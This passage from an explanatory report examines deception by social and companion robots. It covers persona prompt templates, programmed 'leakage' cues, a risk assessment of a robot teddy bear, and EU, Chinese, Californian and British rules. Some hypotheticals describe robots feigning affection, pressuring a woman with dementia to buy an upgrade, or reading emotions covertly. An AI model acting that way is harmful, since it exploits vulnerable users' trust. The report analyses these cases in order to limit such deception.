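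- **User adaptation:** how it adjusts to someone's age, language or cognitive ability.
- **Ethical red lines:** what it must never say or do.

A companion's capability boundary could state that the robot has never travelled, eaten or swum. The prompt could also include instructions for answering questions about the robot's experiences, because a flat "I have none" ends the conversation. A robot could say that it has not enjoyed a novel as a reader would, then discuss the plot and ask what the user thought of the ending. This might satisfy the woman who wanted to talk to Furhat about a Nobel laureate, without giving the robot a false biography.

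The template is untested on users. Ashok and colleagues discussed robot personas with 27 experts in human-robot interaction, who agreed with their concerns about deception and safety, but this does not show that the template works. A language model may fail to follow its prompt, especially in a long conversation. Before selling a robot that uses the template, a developer could run thousands of simulated conversations and count how often the robot claimed to have feelings or a past.

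The experts also thought a prompt could not keep a robot's identity consistent over time without a suitable memory system. But memory can also undermine a good prompt, as when Furhat's program saved things the robot had made up for use in later conversations. Developers could prevent this by storing facts about the user separately and never saving the model's statements about itself. If users or carers could read and delete the stored notes, they would also see that the robot's apparent thoughtfulness comes from a database.

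### Letting users choose how lifelike a robot is

Because viewers disagreed about which version of Pepper they preferred, Winkle and colleagues proposed letting users adjust how lifelike a coach is. Experts in Ashok and colleagues' discussions also rejected a single persona for everyone. But people's preferences after watching fixed versions do not show what they would choose at home, or whether having the choice would leave them less mistaken about the robot.

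Letting users adjust a robot's lifelike behaviour could itself show them that the behaviour is artificial. A woman who turns off a robot cat's breathing learns that the breathing was a setting. If she later turns it back on because she likes it, she is playing along with something she understands. This would be a good reason to give users a visible switch rather than hide the option in a carer's app.

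The switch would help less if she forgot what it did. A relative might then have to choose the setting, and might prefer the most lifelike one because it keeps her occupied. Lonely users might also choose the setting that makes them most dependent. A sensible default would be the least lifelike version that still does the job, which would not claim to have feelings unless someone asked for that. Designers would also have to make changes gradual or explain them, because a companion that suddenly stops acting affectionate could upset someone who does not know why.

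### Robots that show signs of lying

In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025) propose that a robot that deceives people for their own good should show signs that it is doing so. When people lie, they may hesitate, blink more or speak at a higher pitch, which psychologists call leakage. Esposito and colleagues want to program similar signs into robots, so that a patient told a white lie also gets a hint that it is one.

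Researchers have designed, but not yet run, an experiment in which students would play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, while a robot called Furhat gave them feedback. One group would get accurate feedback, another false praise in a calm voice, and a third the same false praise with signs of discomfort. To show discomfort, Furhat would widen its eyes as if afraid, blink 50 per cent more often, raise its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on some words and add pauses of 300 to 500 milliseconds. The researchers predict that students will trust the robot more when it shows discomfort than when it gives false praise calmly, but less than when its feedback is accurate.

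People who struggle to notice when other people lie may do no better with a robot that copies human signs of lying. According to the paper, research on human lying has produced inconsistent results, and one large analysis found only higher pitch and wider pupils to be particularly reliable signs. Children and people with dementia most need the warning these signs are meant to give, but they may be the least likely to understand it.

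The proposal also adds a second deception, because Furhat's frightened eyes would signal a nervousness it does not have. Esposito and colleagues expect the signs to make the robot seem more humanlike and its actions more intentional, whereas a reminder that it is a machine should have the opposite effect. In a clinic, a robot that looked nervous could also frighten a patient who thought it was hiding bad news.

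Software can add signs of deception, such as hesitation, to a sentence only if it has a record that the sentence is false. A designer can mark false praise in a script, but a language model can produce a false statement that the system has not identified as false. The robot would then say it fluently, and a user who had learned to watch for hesitation would have more reason to believe it.

For planned encouragement, a plain label would be easier to understand. A coach's screen could show "measured" beside a count and "encouragement" beside "You're doing great". This is also untested, and the label might make the praise less motivating for some patients. But they would know which of the robot's remarks to rely on when deciding whether to continue a painful exercise.

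## Standards, laws and who is responsible

Robot makers can follow voluntary standards on deception, and in some places they must also obey laws about AI that talks to people. Most of these laws are meant to ensure users know they are dealing with a machine. They do much less to protect users who know this and still believe the machine loves them.

### Assessing a robot teddy bear

An ethical risk assessment is a structured list of a robot's ethical hazards, the risks they pose and ways to reduce them. It extends the assessments safety engineers already make of physical dangers. Alan Winfield and Katie Winkle tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear, which Winfield describes in Robohub's *RoboTED* (2020). RoboTed talks through an online chatbot, recognises its owner with cameras in its eyes, and responds to hugs and tickles. Parents can also use it to mind a child from elsewhere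 by watching, listening and speaking through it.

The assessment uses definitions from the British standard BS 8611. An ethical harm is anything likely to compromise "psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. The risk is the probability of harm, given how often and how severely the hazard affects people. For each hazard, the assessors describe the risk, rate it high, medium or low, and list ways to reduce it. Applied to RoboTed's hugs, with invented details, the process might go like this:

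1. Identify the hazard. The bear turns towards the child, uses her name and responds when she hugs it.
2. Describe and rate the risk. She may conclude that it loves her and play with it instead of with other children. The team rates this as medium, because she would use the bear every day but also has friends at school.
3. Reduce the risk. The developers remove any claims of affection and make the bear end each session after half an hour.
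4. Check the result. Several families try the new version for a month, and researchers ask the children what the bear can feel. If most still say that it loves them, the team goes back to the third step.

Winfield mentions one new function that resulted from the real assessment, in which the bear announces "RoboTed needs to sleep now". This gives a child a gentle reason to stop playing. But robots do not need sleep, so the remedy is a small superficial state deception. It would become hidden state deception if parents kept watching through the bear's eyes while it was supposedly asleep. Having the bear say "It's time to stop playing" instead would avoid both problems. Assessors therefore need to examine their remedies as carefully as the original design.

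Winfield warns that the method is subjective and works only if the team can imagine what might go wrong. The definition of harm also has a gap, because an assessor looking only for damage to well-being might record no risk for the widower who never learns that his grandson did not write the messages.

### What the standards ask for

The standard BS 8611 appeared in 2016. *Do no harm, don't discriminate*, a press report on its launch, notes that it listed robot deception and robot addiction among the hazards manufacturers should consider. The standard advised designers to avoid deception through a robot's behaviour or appearance, to make clear that the robot is a robot, and to use anthropomorphism only for limited, well-defined and socially accepted purposes.

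The 2016 edition did not define deception. It included unintentional deception, which Sorell and Draper's definition excludes, but it did not specify whether a person must hold a false belief or need only react as if the robot were alive. Two teams could therefore assess the same line, such as "I'm pleased to meet you", and disagree about whether it posed a hazard.

The British Standards Institution withdrew that edition in March 2023 and replaced it with a new one. According to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the changes to its main table and two of its clauses help users identify ethical risks. The standard is still guidance, so companies can sell robots without following it.

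The British principle that Sorell and Draper discussed is not binding either. It opposes deception that exploits vulnerable users and calls for a robot's machine nature to be transparent. The first part does not clearly forbid deception meant to help. If a care home lets a resident think a robot cat is alive because this calms her, it may not be exploiting her, though it does fail the second part.

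The IEEE, an international engineering association, has two relevant voluntary standards. IEEE 7001, from 2021, sets out levels of transparency that assessors can test. At one of the middle levels, users can ask a robot why it has just done something and get an immediate explanation. IEEE 7014, from 2024, concerns emulated empathy and covers systems that detect people's emotions or simulate emotions.

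### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act contains both bans and duties to inform. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. Another covers AI that distorts behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the AI causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The law firm Wiggin cites the Commission's example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges.

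These bans can apply to a robot and to any of Danaher's three types of deception, but only in serious cases. They would rarely cover a companion that comforts someone with false affection, but might cover one that uses that affection to obtain the person's savings. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but neither concerns deception by companions.

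Article 50 is more relevant to everyday use. Since 2 August 2026, makers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The rule also covers products that were already on sale. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) name humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets. A maker that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

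No notice is necessary when it is obvious that someone is interacting with AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the example of a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts. Under the Commission's narrow interpretation, this exception does not cover a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. A maker also cannot rely on it if the likely users include people for whom the machine's nature is less obvious, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities.

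The Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. It expects periodic reminders for AI companions and for vulnerable users, including elderly people. A system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. Neither a sentence in the terms of use nor a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" is sufficient.

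However, Article 50 only requires a notice that people are dealing with something artificial. In the Dutch experiment with NAO, children's beliefs changed when an adult told them that the robot could not think or feel. Article 50 does not require anyone to say this. A companion can therefore meet the requirement by announcing that it is AI, and still tell its user that it missed her.

Article 50 largely does not cover two other false impressions. The first is that a robot is a live animal. Some people with dementia believe this of simple robot cats that purr when a sensor detects a touch, but the article applies only to AI systems, so it may not cover such cats. The second is that nobody is listening. When a remote operator speaks through a robot, the user may need to know that a person can hear them, but the article requires a notice only about the machine.

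The article does cover one kind of hidden state deception. An organisation that uses AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, must tell those people. Such systems also count as high-risk, or are banned in workplaces and education, with some exceptions. But the EU has postponed the detailed rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA.

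Consumer law covers robots whether or not they use AI. The Commission says companies may not mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics and must describe them before a sale. A robot coach advertised as checking patients' form when it only counts repetitions could break these rules. Consumer law is therefore better suited than Article 50 to dealing with false claims about what a robot can do.

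From August 2030, a new EU toy safety regulation will require makers to consider children's mental health as well as physical dangers. Until then, an older directive applies, which mainly covers physical, chemical and similar hazards.

### Rules in China and California

China regulates the emotional side of companionship more directly, through measures on humanlike AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Services for learning and education are exempt, which would exclude many robot teachers.

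The measures apply less clearly to robots. The draft version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered "products or services", but the final text refers only to services. The measures probably still cover a talking robot whose words come from a company's servers, because the service can take any form, including audio. They are less likely to cover a robot that generates all its speech itself.

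Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. They may not foster emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly. A companion that responded to a goodbye with "Don't go yet, I get lonely" would probably break this rule. Providers must also announce in advance that a service is closing, if they can. Such a rule would have given the families who owned Moxie more warning.

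The protections for older people are weaker than those for children. Providers must give older users guidance and prominent safety warnings. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft would also have banned services that imitate older users' relatives. In Latham & Watkins' summary of the final measures, the ban on virtual relatives and partners covers only minors, so a company could offer a widow with dementia a robot that talks like her late husband.

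*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and proposes also considering mental condition. This would help people who develop dementia in their fifties, whom protections for the elderly may miss. The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 dollars) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

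California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include a robot. As passed in 2025, it requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. Few people would mistake a small tabletop robot for a human, so the requirement does little about the false impressions such robots usually create. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI. In January 2026 the law's author, Senator Steve Padilla, proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots.

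### A talking companion for someone with dementia

Suppose Edith, who has moderate dementia, lives in a care home in Belgium. The home gives her a robot that talks using a language model and estimates her mood from her face and voice. The maker has programmed it to tell her several times a day that it is an AI robot. The table shows how the EU rules would probably apply to things the robot or its maker might do.

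| Conduct | Type of deception | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| The robot tells Edith "I missed you" | Superficial state | Lawful, as long as it has also told her that it is AI |
| It promises that her late husband will visit tomorrow | External state | Lawful, unless it distorts her behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| It estimates her mood without anyone telling her | Hidden state | Unlawful, because the care home must inform her |
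| It says it will be sad unless she buys an upgrade | Superficial state | Possibly unlawful under consumer law, and banned by the AI Act if significant harm is likely |
| An advertisement tells her family that it truly understands her | Superficial state | Possibly unlawful under consumer law |

The first two rows describe things that could mislead Edith every day without breaking a rule. If she asked "Do you love me?" and the robot answered "I'm an AI, and I love you very much", its maker could argue that the answer disclosed everything Article 50 requires.

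The third row would change if Edith lived with her daughter and the daughter had bought the robot. Under Article 50, only those who use an emotion recognition system in a professional capacity must tell people about it, so the daughter would not have to tell Edith. Data protection law might still require the maker to inform her. The rule is therefore weakest in private homes, where there may be no trained staff to notice a problem.

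### Who could answer for a false impression

If Edith comes to believe that the robot loves her, several people may have contributed to that belief. Sharkey and Sharkey first rule out holding the robot responsible, because it does only what people have programmed or trained it to do.

In *Social robotics and deception*, Carli separates anthropomorphism from "anthropomorphisation", a developer's deliberate choice to build in humanlike features. This distinction answers designers who might blame Edith for reading too much into their machine, since she did not choose the robot's large eyes or affectionate voice. Carli argues that developers have the expertise to foresee how people will respond to such features and to correct harmful effects. Fully rational adults respond to them too, so Edith's dementia is not to blame.

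Foresight is a good basis for responsibility because it does not require anyone to have meant to deceive the user. A designer may be unable to predict a particular sentence from a language model, but can easily predict that a companion instructed to be loving will claim to love people.

The maker is more responsible than its individual designers because it decides what to sell and to whom, and it can change the robot after the sale. Article 50 also makes it responsible for telling users that they are dealing with AI. Marketers are responsible for the claims they add. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of Cozmo, a small toy robot whose advertising claimed that it had "real emotions". A designer may have intended the robot's expressions of emotion as a game, but the advertising presented them as real.

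Unlike the maker, the care home knows how Edith reacts to the robot. If staff see her refusing meals so that the robot can eat, they can take the robot away or explain it differently, but the maker may never hear about the problem. Staff can also create a false impression themselves, as when carers told one resident that a robot cat was waiting for her. Under the AI Act, the home, not the individual carer, counts as the user of the system. A home that substantially modified a companion and offered it under its own name could also take on a maker's duties.

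Edith's family may have chosen the robot and described it to her. It would be unfair to expect Edith's daughter to know what the software does when the maker has not told her, but she is responsible for what she knows. If she tells Edith that the robot is lonely without her, she is responsible for that claim because it did not come from the maker.

Several parties can share responsibility for a deception, and each can still bear a significant part of it. A practical way to divide it is to ask who controlled the misleading cue, who could foresee its effect on this person, and who could have corrected it. By these tests, the maker is mainly responsible when a robot says "I missed you", and the care home is responsible when a nurse says the robot loves Edith. The laws follow this division only partly, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act regulates what the system discloses, not how staff or relatives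 describe it.

### Approval before sensitive use

Carli notes that no outside body enforces ethical guidelines. Sharkey and Sharkey propose a stronger system, modelled on the approval of medicines, that would prohibit robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people by default. A maker could sell a robot for these groups only after providing convincing evidence that it benefits users' well-being and does not cause psychological harm or undermine their rights. A quality mark would identify approved products.

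They prefer this to Matthias Scheutz's idea that robots should constantly remind people that they are machines. They doubt that reminders would prevent attachment, and think the reminders might spoil the comfort that a robot pet provides. The EU has since moved some way towards such reminders.

The main advantage of their proposal is that someone would have to look for harm before a product reached thousands of people. It would also give makers a reason to pay for missing studies, such as long trials that measure whether relatives visit less. But the regulator would have to decide what to compare a robot with. Judging by the pleasure residents showed in the Australian trial, PARO might pass a comparison with usual care but fail one with the same toy switched off. Few companies could afford a trial as large as the Australian one.

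Unlike a medicine, a companion can also change after approval, since an update can alter its character overnight. China's measures offer a partial model. Providers must themselves assess a service's safety before launch, and again when new technology changes it significantly or when it reaches a million registered users. The assessments cover safeguards, data and the protection of older users, and provincial authorities review the reports. Sharkey and Sharkey would require evidence that the robot benefits its users, which neither the Chinese measures nor Article 50 requires.
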